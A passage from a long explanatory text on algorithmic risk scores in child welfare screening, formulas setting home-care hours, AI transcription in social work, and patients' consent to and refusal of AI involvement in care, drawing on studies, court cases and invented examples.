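For roughly the first year and a half, a technical fault gave screeners some wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero instead of a family's real history, so the software scored parents with long records as if they had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided in 11,802 reports.

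The tool influenced staff. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score was high enough to make investigation the default, up from 58% before. But they often noticed when a score was too low. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others.

Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had chosen well. Among the families investigated in that range, the agency offered services to more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. These decisions are better evidence than the screeners' agreement with the corrected model, because the investigators had not seen the scores.

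Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the software marked for investigation by default, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake, though some of the wrongly marked families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught so many errors because they could open the same records that the software had misread, and because they had learned the job without a score. The tool gave no explanation, so there was no convincing summary to discourage staff from reading the records themselves. Fewer staff will have experience of working without a score as the workforce changes. When researchers interviewed nine screeners in 2021, four had never done the job without the tool.

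The fault usually changed scores only slightly, and it affected inputs that staff could check. The study therefore shows that screeners can often detect bad data, but it provides much less evidence on whether they can recognise when a correctly calculated score is misleading for a particular family.

### The dispute over racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff reduced or increased the tool's racial disparities. They compared staff's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. In their original analysis, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

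The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, at a score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
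| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The new analysis confirmed the main finding but not a finding about accuracy. The original analysis had found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, while the new one found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data which was better. The comparison was doubtful anyway, because the decision whether to investigate changes a child's chance of entering foster care.

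The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more families. On the corrected figures, it would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. That makes the comparison less fair, but it does not explain the whole difference. If the county investigated only children with a foster care score of 18 or more, it would investigate about 27% of the Black and white children, and the gap would still be 11.7 points.

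Screeners told Cheng and colleagues that the tool exaggerated risk for families with long histories of contact with public services. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so correcting for this exaggeration case by case would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended to. One family had used public mental health services more than 50 times and scored 20, but the screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Another screener recommended investigating a family that scored only 11. The mother allegedly used drugs, some of her four children were young, one had recently missed school, and some had serious dental problems. The screener said one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough.

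Staff disagreed about how to treat race. Two screeners and three supervisors said they did not look at it. Five screeners said they considered it because people report Black families too readily. One described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The dentist had known about this and not reported it, and the screener thought that was because the boy was white.

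Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They compared staff's decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before then, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. This gap is larger than the one in the table partly because the study counted reports instead of children and covered more years.

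Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed the gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or about 65%, for the highest scores, where the effect was greatest. They attribute much of this to the rule that makes investigation the default, which leaves less room for personal bias. They also found a fall in the share of reports that staff closed but where the child entered foster care within six months, by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. This suggests that the tool led staff to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have missed.

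Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped to build the tool and still work with the county. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the result. The study's yearly figures are a more specific reason for caution. The overall gap shrank sharply when the tool was introduced and then grew back partway, although the reduction for high-risk reports lasted.

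These findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Staff using the tool had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone or staff without it, although in the table the improvement over staff without it is less than a point. The papers do disagree about human control. Cheng and colleagues credit staff's freedom to depart from the score, while Rittenhouse and colleagues give much of the credit to a rule that restricts that freedom. Both could be right if discretion corrects errors in ordinary cases and the default stops staff from overlooking serious cases.

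A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since poverty increases the risk of maltreatment and is more common among Black families. Harm to children would be a better measure. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which hundreds of child protection workers used a similar score, based on records they could already see. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Access to the score helped them protect children from the most severe harm and halved disparities in harm by race and income, among other characteristics. This is the strongest evidence for giving staff such a score, but it does not support automating the decisions, because staff made all of them.

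### What the screeners know

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Staff often had information that the tool's score did not include. In one case, the tool had counted a father's history although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the caller was worried about a relative who had come to stay, but the tool had not included that relative and the score was low.

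Staff also considered why someone had made a report. Repeated reports can raise a score, but separated parents may repeatedly report each other during a dispute. The tool includes only broad categories of allegation, such as "Parent/Child Conflict", so it cannot distinguish a parent who swears from one who frightens a child, though a screener who has just spoken to the caller may be able to.

The same staff knew little about the tool. Most could not say what data it used, and one asked the interviewer to explain it. The tool's designers and managers had told them little because they feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners taught themselves by guessing a family's score before running the tool, or by leaving out one relative and running it again to see what changed.

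The designers' worry is reasonable, but a determined screener could find the inputs in the detailed documentation the county publishes online. Withholding the list from staff mainly makes it harder for them to notice when the tool has missed something or when they are about to count a factor twice. For example, a screener who doesn't know that a mother's old conviction has already raised the score may treat it as an additional reason to investigate.

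Kawakami and colleagues show that staff have relevant knowledge, but not how often it leads them to the right decision. Paul Meehl's warning that professionals find too many exceptions to formulas applies here. Screeners also get little chance to improve, because the county does not normally tell them what happened to the families they reviewed. A monthly summary of outcomes, covering cases where they followed the score and cases where they overrode it, would be an easy way to give them this feedback.

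### Formulas that set home care hours and budgets

Arkansas gave its assessors much less control. The state's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for home care for some disabled and older people who would qualify for a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to recommend how many hours of help they should get. The state then introduced an algorithm. The nurse still visited, but she asked a fixed list of questions, and the algorithm used the answers to assign the person to one of 23 groups, which determined the hours. The nurse could not add hours even when she saw that the person needed more.

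Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week, or eight hours a day. Although her condition had not improved, the algorithm reduced this to 32 hours a week, or about four and a half hours a day.

Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who represented people affected by the cuts, found that some answers made little sense when the algorithm used them. For example, an assessor recorded that a man who had lost a foot had no problems with it. The litigation also exposed software errors, including one involving cerebral palsy that gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A nurse with the power to increase hours could have protected some of them before anyone found the cause.

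In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. The following year, a trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced it, because the state had not given the public proper notice. This procedural ruling did not establish a right to have a nurse set a person's hours.

A federal court in Idaho looked more closely at the formula. The state used it to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, such as autism or an intellectual disability, who needed support to live outside an institution. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and the formula converted them into a sum of money. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state at first refused to reveal how the formula worked, calling it a trade secret. People could appeal, but they could hardly identify an error in a calculation they were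 not allowed to see.

In K.W. v. Armstrong (2016), the judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of support, violating their constitutional right to due process (a fair procedure). Idaho had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because they were incomplete or wrong, and had built the formula from the rest. The judge required the state to correct the formula, test it regularly and explain budget cuts better. This ruling does more for people receiving care than the Arkansas one, because it concerns whether the calculation is reliable and whether a person can challenge it.

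There is a good argument for using formulas to allocate care. Two nurses may recommend quite different hours of care for people with the same needs, and a confident family may get more from a sympathetic nurse than a person living alone who dislikes asking for help. When the budget is fixed, extra hours for one person can mean fewer for another. Arkansas defended its algorithm as fairer and more consistent for similar reasons.

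But a state can keep most of that consistency without making the formula's result final. It could use the formula for a first estimate, let assessors depart from it if they record a reason, and regularly check whether some assessors or groups of people account for most of the departures. If nurses kept adding hours for people with cerebral palsy, the pattern would reveal the fault. In Arkansas, as with Australia's home care tool, assessors could influence the result only through the assessment answers, which tempts conscientious assessors to exaggerate a person's needs. This makes the data, and therefore the formula's results, less reliable.

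Courts are a slow substitute for an override. In Arkansas, the final ruling came two years after the change, and in Idaho it came about five years after the cuts, although temporary orders protected some people in the meantime.

### Transcription tools in social work

British social workers seem to object much more to risk scores than to AI that helps with paperwork. Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, interviewed 13 people from the profession in early 2023. All of them opposed algorithms that make or advise on decisions, but they were interested in AI that would reduce administration. The sample was small and recruited through a professional association, but many more councils have since bought generative tools than predictive ones, which is consistent with the interviews.

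The most popular tools record a conversation, transcribe it and draft a summary or assessment. For a 2026 study of their use, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 people from 17 councils. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, says the interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 and included managers as well as social workers.

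*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes the findings on behalf of the institute. Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. They spend only about 20% of their working week (roughly seven of 37 hours) with the people they support, and many said the tools gave them more time for this. Some used the tools only for transcripts, while others also used the summaries. Some dictated notes between visits, and some avoided recording certain families.

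Interviewees had caught serious errors. Some were obvious, such as gibberish in place of a name. Others were more dangerous, including a false report that someone had thought about suicide. A colleague who read that might send a crisis team, or a court might consider it when deciding where a child should live.

Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but some checked a draft for a few minutes and others for hours. They also differed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. The study cannot show how many errors they missed, since the social workers could only describe the ones they noticed. It also cannot show whether longer checks found more errors.

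Social workers are badly placed to find some kinds of error. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. Like the racial bias in the American algorithm that predicted health care costs, it would show up only when someone compared many cases. The council or the supplier has to make that comparison, but the institute found that many councils had relied on small pilots with limited evaluation.

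### Time savings and checking

The British government has promoted these tools by citing a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, in which they reportedly cut the time social workers spent on notes and assessments by more than half. Staff save less time when they check the drafts carefully.

Suppose a social worker normally takes two hours to write an assessment, and software reduces this to 45 minutes. If she then spends 30 minutes comparing the draft with the recording, she saves 45 minutes instead of 75. If her manager has already filled the full 75 minutes with another case, she has to skip the check or work late. Parker reports that social workers mostly controlled the time they had saved, but one team leader expected that councils might later use it to increase caseloads. Councils could prevent this by measuring how long a proper check takes during the pilot and subtracting it from the savings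 they promise.

A fair evaluation would also compare the AI drafts with what social workers write without AI. A tired social worker who types up a visit three days later will forget some things and may misremember others. Parker accepts that a well-used tool might produce records as good as hers or better. Most evaluations measure time, which is easy to measure but doesn't show which records are better. A council could ask independent reviewers to compare both kinds of notes with recordings of the same visits, counting errors and important omissions without knowing which notes AI had drafted.

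### From transcription to inference

A tool sold for note-taking can both transcribe what someone said and add its own inferences, such as that the person is depressed or cannot manage alone. In a fluent summary, readers may be unable to tell which statements were spoken and which were inferred.

The Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), a British charity that advises on good practice, raised this problem in August 2026. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, summarises SCIE's conversations with four technology suppliers and two other organisations in the sector, plus a meeting attended by 54 people from councils and other parts of adult social care. Lacey says this was not a formal research study. The report does not count how many people held each view, and suppliers have an interest in how councils see their products. It is useful for identifying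 problems staff face, but not for estimating how common they are.

Contributors were concerned that records did not clearly separate what the person had said, what the AI had inferred and what the practitioner had concluded. An invented example shows how this can happen. A social worker visits Mr Doyle, an 82-year-old widower, records their conversation and dictates a few thoughts in the car afterwards. The software produces this note:

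*Mr Doyle no longer cooks hot meals. He is low in mood and at risk of self-neglect. He fell in the garden last month. He would benefit from a rail by the back step.*

All four sentences have the same confident tone, but they have different origins:

| Statement in the note | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| He no longer cooks hot meals | Mr Doyle said he "can't be bothered" to cook |
| He is low in mood and at risk of self-neglect | The software inferred this from the remark about cooking |
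| He fell in the garden last month | Mr Doyle said so |
| He would benefit from a rail | The social worker concluded this after looking at the step |

Mr Doyle had also said he eats a cooked lunch with friends at a club most days. The software left this out, which made its inference look more plausible. A manager who reads the note will probably assume the social worker judged that he was neglecting himself. If the council later uses the note to decide his care, he may get meal deliveries he doesn't want, or a relative may cite it as evidence that he should move into a care home.

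For each sentence in the summary, the social worker has to ask who said it or decided it. Checking the transcript for misheard words would not reveal the problem, since every word in it could be correct. She also has to ask what is missing, which is harder because nothing on the screen prompts her. Her memory is most useful here, so she should check the note on the same day and, ideally, write down the two or three most important points before she reads the draft.

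A better note would keep the three kinds of statement apart:

*Mr Doyle said that he can't be bothered to cook but eats a cooked lunch at his club on most days. He said that he fell in the garden last month. Social worker's view: a rail by the back step would make another fall less likely. No concerns about mood or self-neglect arose during the visit.*

The social worker should write the last sentence only if she had considered his mood. If she had not, the software's suggestion might be a good reason to ask him about it next time. An inference can raise a useful question for the social worker, but it should not enter the record as a finding until she has answered that question.

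Social workers' notes have always mixed facts with opinions, but a social worker who writes her own note knows which parts are her opinion. If she edits an AI draft a week after a visit, she may not remember whether "low in mood" was something the client said, something she thought or something the software added. An AI tool that later summarises the file cannot determine the source either, and may repeat the phrase as an established fact.

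Lacey reports broad agreement that practitioners must stay accountable, and that councils should build review, challenge, amendment and sign-off into everyday work instead of assuming they happen. Contributors wanted councils to monitor summaries separately from transcripts, looking for critical omissions, bias and disrespectful language. They had not settled how a record should show that AI helped draft it. One practical answer would be to link each sentence to the relevant part of the recording and flag any sentence without a source, though such links could mislead staff as CORA's citations misled physicians.

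Never-skilling is a risk in social work too, and contributors were especially worried about students and newly qualified staff. Social workers often discover while writing an assessment that they do not yet understand a family. But contributors expected that staff would use unapproved tools if AI tools were banned. A supervisor could instead ask students to write some analyses alone before they see the AI's version.

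## Consent to AI involvement and the right to refuse it

A social worker usually asks whether the person minds before she records a visit with an AI note-taker. Someone who answers "that's fine" may be agreeing to the recording, to the software's part in the assessment, or to the care that follows. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) separates three issues that the phrase "consent for medical AI" can cover, and the same distinction applies in social care.

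Agreeing to AI taking part in a decision is separate from consenting to an intervention on the body, such as removing a growth or helping someone wash. It is also separate from the lawful basis for using personal data, which is the legal ground for processing it. That basis need not be consent. A council, for example, may instead rely on its statutory duty to assess people's needs.

| | In hospital | In home care | If a capable adult says no |
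|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the body | Removing a growth | Help with washing | Staff must not go ahead |
| Use of data | Storing scan images | Keeping assessment answers | It may continue if the lawful basis is not consent |
| AI's part in the decision | Software marks suspicious growths | Software suggests weekly hours | It usually depends on local policy |

Agreement to one of these does not imply agreement to the others, and permission to use data covers only the purpose that staff explained. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) describes an American chiropractor whose patients had let him record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under federal wiretapping law.

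### What doctors must disclose

The leading British case on what doctors must tell patients is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk because she believed that most women told of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left the baby with a catastrophic injury.

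The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court refused to judge the obstetrician's silence by whether other responsible doctors would also have kept silent.

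Whether a risk is material depends on its probability, how the harm would affect the patient's life, and what else she could choose. The judges described the doctor's role as one of dialogue with the patient, which a signed form cannot replace. Doctors may leave out risks that a patient does not want to hear about, or that would seriously damage her health if she knew about them. They may also treat a patient without this discussion if she needs urgent care and is unable to decide. Critics had argued that appointments are too short for such discussions, but the judges replied that a legal duty is necessary so that even hurried doctors have them.

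American states are roughly evenly divided between two standards for what doctors must tell patients. One, which comes from the 1972 case *Canterbury v. Spence* and resembles the British test, requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The other requires them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. If few doctors mention AI, the second standard will rarely require a doctor to disclose its use.

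All these tests concern a treatment's risks and alternatives, so they often protect patients even when nobody mentions AI. For example, the hospital treating the violin maker with bowel cancer uses software that ranks drugs by survival alone. Under the British test, her oncologist must tell her about the risk to her hands and about gentler drugs, whether or not software ranked the drugs.

The AI's role may sometimes be material. Suppose a surgeon tells an 88-year-old man that his risk of a serious complication is 4%, a figure from a model tested on very few people over 80. A reasonable patient would want to know that the figure may be wrong for him, and the surgeon can hardly explain why without mentioning the model. The AI's role could also be material under the part of the test about the particular patient, for example if a woman has told her doctor that an automated error once harmed her.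 But a court might decide that software is a way of reaching a recommendation, not a risk of the treatment.

Gerke and Simon conclude that under American informed consent law, with a few exceptions, doctors currently have no duty to tell patients that AI helped them reach a recommendation. Doctors are even less likely to have to disclose note-taking software, which plays no part in choosing treatment. Gerke and Simon worry that doctors who don't have to explain a tool's risks have less reason to learn about them.

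Consent law is also hard to enforce, because a patient who never learned about the AI would normally have to show that knowing would have changed her choice and prevented the harm. Montgomery won partly because her own obstetrician testified that diabetic women who knew of the risk would choose a caesarean.

Some legislatures have therefore created separate duties to disclose AI use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, while Italy requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. California requires a notice on AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information unless a doctor has read and reviewed them.

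### Should staff tell people that they used AI?

People cannot question the use of AI in their care if they do not know about it. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that a patient who knows AI contributed to a scan is better able to ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody would otherwise notice. Failing to tell patients about AI can also mislead them. In The Hastings Center's *A Patient’s Journey with Medical AI*, a fictional patient, Mrs. Jones, shares details of her health with a chatbot that she takes to be a clinician.

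Opponents of requiring consent or disclosure say AI is one of many tools behind a decision. A bioinformatician quoted in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture or have to disclose that they looked something up in the middle of the night. Physicians in the same focus groups feared that mandatory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork, though patient advocates and ethicists generally favoured telling patients about AI use.

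The suture comparison is a better argument against asking patients for permission than against informing them. A surgeon does not need a patient's approval to use ordinary thread, but she should answer if he asks about it, and she should certainly tell him if the thread is experimental.

Disclosure can also become an excuse for using a bad tool. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a patient's consent does not justify using AI that a physician has credible reason to think is faulty. The hospital has to establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before it asks patients for consent. A respondent to the British pilot survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* was similarly worried that staff could use consent to shift responsibility for AI onto patients.

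Patients differ in how much they want to know about the use of AI in their care. In the individual and group interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes American focus groups whose participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI and to dispute or correct its recommendations. These studies show the range of views but not how common each one is.

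Koliou and colleagues describe a randomised British experiment that used written scenarios about AI-supported consent. Although 87.6% of participants judged the consent valid, only 59.5% were satisfied with the conversation. When researchers attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or a surgeon, satisfaction exceeded 93%. The experiment tested AI's part in the consent conversation, so it does not show how people react when a doctor mentions using an AI diagnostic tool. In another simulation, about tonsil removal, 86% found the AI's information clear but only 42% felt reassured about the security of their data. Some people who object to AI may really be objecting to where their information goes.

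A sensible rule is to match disclosure to what the software does. Koliou and colleagues would require staff to tell each patient about the use of software for a chatbot, a personal risk estimate or a ranked list of treatments, but not for correcting the grammar of an approved leaflet. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, adds that staff should say what the AI is doing in a patient's care, since patients learn almost nothing from "we use AI".

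### Ploug and Holm's right to refuse

In 2020 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients should be able to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning and have a physician do both. Their reasons were that physicians help patients work out what they want and act on it, that AI systems can be biased in ways nobody can inspect, and that a patient may reasonably fear what medical AI will do to society. The right would not extend to every piece of equipment that contains AI.

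Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, call fear about AI's effects on society the best justification for a right to refuse it, because refusal lets patients act on their concerns as citizens. They add that these concerns must be rational and of a kind that citizens can defend to one another. That condition would be awkward to apply in a clinic, because a doctor might have to assess a patient's politics before accepting a refusal. Doctors already accept a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood without judging the theology. Respect for people's control over their own lives seems a simpler basis for the right.

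The objection that AI is just another tool applies here too. Ploug and Holm reply that a doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis and adapt the explanation for a frightened or confused patient. A patient can also ask a doctor to reconsider, whereas a fixed model given the same data will repeat its mistake. This reply is convincing when a doctor passes on a diagnosis she cannot explain, but much less so when she has examined the patient and can defend the diagnosis herself.

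In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing AI to a trainee. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part in their operation, but they cannot dictate how a surgeon thinks. Temsah and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of refusal. A patient who objects to their records being sent to a particular company is asking the hospital not to do something, and often has a strong claim. A patient who wants a whole team to work without AI is asking for staff and time, and the hospital may reasonably say no if other patients would lose care.

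How much extra work it takes to let patients refuse AI depends on how many refuse and whether staff can still provide the service without it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading of mammograms by 44%. For 100,000 women, that would reduce 200,000 readings to 112,000. If 5% of the women refused AI and had two human readers instead, radiologists would do 4,400 extra readings, and the service would keep 95% of the reduction. That assumes the service still has enough skilled radiologists. Removing AI from a hospital's whole record system for one patient would be far harder.

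Refusal can also mean worse care. MASAI found a larger share of cancers with AI support, so a woman who refuses it may be more likely to have a cancer missed. She should know this, but she is free to refuse screening altogether, so choosing a somewhat less sensitive version is acceptable too. Temsah and colleagues point out that refusal can be a rational response to weak evidence, for instance when developers have barely tested a model on people like the patient. They say that patients who refuse should still receive otherwise appropriate care, but that staff should be honest about slower reviews or the lack of an equivalent service.

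By 2023, Ploug and Holm thought the right to refuse did not adequately protect patients from AI's errors. A patient who refuses AI avoids a wrong diagnosis but does nothing to correct it, and she loses the benefits of AI. As those benefits grow, patients may agree to its use out of habit. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from a different AI system. They would also give patients a right to choose a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to produce a better result.

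A second opinion from another AI system is more useful to a patient who mainly wants the right answer, provided the two systems do not make the same errors. It does not help a patient who objects to being assessed by a machine at all, so it cannot fully replace the right to refuse.

The law on refusing AI involvement in care is unsettled. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* says that British patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but that it is unclear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject*, neither the European Union nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to avoid automated medical decisions.

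### When people do not feel free to refuse

Gerke and Simon describe a fictional patient, XY, who declines an AI recording because XY wants to ask about using cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. The consent form says that refusing will not affect care. At the clinic, an assistant remarks that "most patients consent", and the doctor says, "I rely on this technology", then asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in. When the doctor later asks whether XY has any other worries, XY says no.

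The clinic now has XY's consent but may have lost the information it needed to explain XY's symptoms. The assistant and the doctor put pressure on XY without threats, by making refusal seem unusual and inconvenient. Gerke and Simon note that this pressure can be stronger for people who defer to authority or who cannot easily find another doctor.

People who use social care often depend even more on the person asking for their consent. Consent was the main topic at SCIE's practice session in August 2026. Lacey reports concern that consent may mean little when people are vulnerable, rely on a service, do not know what the AI is doing or have much less power than the organisation. Contributors also noticed that people may accept technology more readily later in their care than at an early, preventive stage, perhaps because they see more benefit by then or feel less able to say no.

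One question left open was when a council should ask for explicit consent and when it should rely on a statutory duty or public task. For example, a mother under investigation for neglect may fear that refusing to let her social worker record a visit with AI will look like hiding something. If the council would record her anyway, asking for her consent is misleading. The council should instead tell her what it will record, why, and how she can object or correct the result. If the recording is optional, the social worker should be ready to take notes by hand and should not describe a refusal as a lack of cooperation.

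Contributors also asked what people need to understand for their consent to be meaningful. Ploug and Holm think patients need to know how a system uses data, how it may be biased, how well it performs and how work is divided between it and staff. People who depend on a service also need to know what will happen if they refuse.

Another question was how to explain AI without being misleading or too technical. "It helps me with my notes" is simple but misleading if the software also suggests that someone is depressed. "It writes a draft and sometimes guesses how you are feeling, and I check it" is just as easy to understand. Participants in the session also discussed people who lack the capacity to agree or object, for whom staff need a different process.

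Patients who want to refuse AI sometimes have no human alternative. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. They report that patients are not told about the software or its error rate and have no formal way to request a human check. Their evidence comes from published studies and deployment guides rather than patient interviews, so individual clinics may do better. Refusing the software could leave a patient with no reading, so a more realistic protection would be to tell patients about the AI and send disputed or uncertain X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere.

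To test whether people feel free to refuse, a service can compare the answers they give on a form at home with those they give a worker in person. If 15% refuse at home and only 1% in person, the way staff ask is probably influencing the answer.

### What people can correct

People receiving care can also help staff interpret an AI recommendation. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* calls patients "fellow workers", a term from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on Kant. In ordinary shared decision-making, a doctor explains the options and the patient states a preference. A fellow worker also helps decide what the AI's output means and whether it is right.

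The simplest way patients can contribute is by supplying a missing fact or correcting a wrong one. The woman whose opioid risk score included her pet's medicine could have corrected her record in a minute if staff had asked. Patients may also know why an accurate fact, such as a long drive to a pharmacy, is misleading.

Patients can also make clinicians think harder just by asking questions. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* cites research showing that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves but don't know which reasons others will want. A doctor who expects a patient to ask "What makes you agree with the computer?" has to find a reason of her own. This might reduce automation bias, which warnings have done little to prevent, but the paper cites no trial showing that patients' questions reduce it.

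Only the patient can say how much each kind of error matters to her. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher quoted by Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, points out that some patients would do anything to avoid a missed disease, while others mainly want to avoid unnecessary surgery. If a woman considers a missed cancer *k* times as bad as a needless biopsy, she should have the biopsy when her risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). Suppose software puts her risk at 14%. She should have the biopsy if *k* is 10, which gives a threshold of 9%, but not if *k* is 4, which gives a threshold of 20%. Software with a fixed alert threshold would give the same recommendation in both cases, so her preference would not affect it.

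Patients cannot catch every error, and some are too ill or anxious to question anyone. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* acknowledges that inviting patients to give reasons may seem to place too much responsibility on them, but argues that it does not make them liable for the result. Staff still have to look for errors when a patient asks nothing.

### A consent conversation

Mrs Pryce, an invented example, is 79 and lives alone after a stroke. She has 14 hours of home care a week. Her social worker, Tom, is about to review her needs using a program that suggests weekly hours. Before he opens his laptop, he tells her, "I'll ask you about 40 questions, and a computer program will use your answers to suggest a number of hours. It won't use any other information."

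Next he tells her about its known errors: "We checked it against experienced assessors. For about one person in eight, its suggestion was at least three hours a week too low. Most of them were people who have good days and bad days."

He then explains who can overrule the program and what happens if she doesn't want it used: "I can recommend more or fewer hours than the program does. My manager makes the final decision, and she doesn't have to follow the program either. If you don't want me to use it, I'll work out the hours myself, as I did last year. You don't have to give a reason."

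Finally, he gives her a card with a phone number. "If the hours look wrong to you, ring this number within a month and ask for a human review. A senior social worker who hasn't seen the program's answer will visit you, and your 14 hours will continue until she decides."

Tom asks Mrs Pryce to explain all this back to him. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which this method improved understanding in all three studies that tested it. Mrs Pryce says that the computer decides and Tom checks it, so he explains his own role again.

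He also keeps the other kinds of agreement separate. The council has a legal duty to assess her needs, so he tells her which answers it will keep and does not present this as optional. Recording the visit is optional, so he asks whether she agrees to it. Whatever the care plan says, the care worker who helps her wash will still need her consent each morning.

The program suggests 10 hours of care. Tom shows Mrs Pryce the answers behind that figure and asks what they leave out. She had said she could dress herself, which is true, but it takes her 50 minutes and leaves her too tired to make breakfast. He recommends keeping the 14 hours and records why.

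Tom could not have this conversation honestly if the council had never tested the program or if he had no power to depart from it.

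## People who cannot decide for themselves, and the role of families

Mrs Pryce could listen to her social worker, explain the program back to him and refuse it. A man with advanced dementia, a woman unconscious after a crash and a four-year-old can do none of these things, so someone else has to decide for them. That person may receive the same AI recommendation that a capable patient would have discussed with staff, but must find other ways to learn what it leaves out.

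### Capacity, best interests and substituted judgement

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most decisions for people aged 16 and over who cannot decide for themselves. Staff must presume that a person can decide. They must give all practicable help before concluding otherwise, and cannot treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity.

Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. A woman may be able to choose what to eat and whether to see her brother, but not whether to sell her house. She may also be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make in the evening. She lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Software that summarises her file can easily leave out which decision was assessed and when.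 If it shortens "could not weigh the risks of surgery on 3 May" to "lacks capacity", the next reader may not bother to ask her anything.

When a person lacks capacity, whoever is responsible for the decision must act in the person's best interests. The decision-maker is usually a doctor for treatment and often a social worker for council-funded care. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, involve the person as far as possible, and consult relatives and carers where practicable and appropriate. They must also consider whether the decision can wait until the person recovers, and whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

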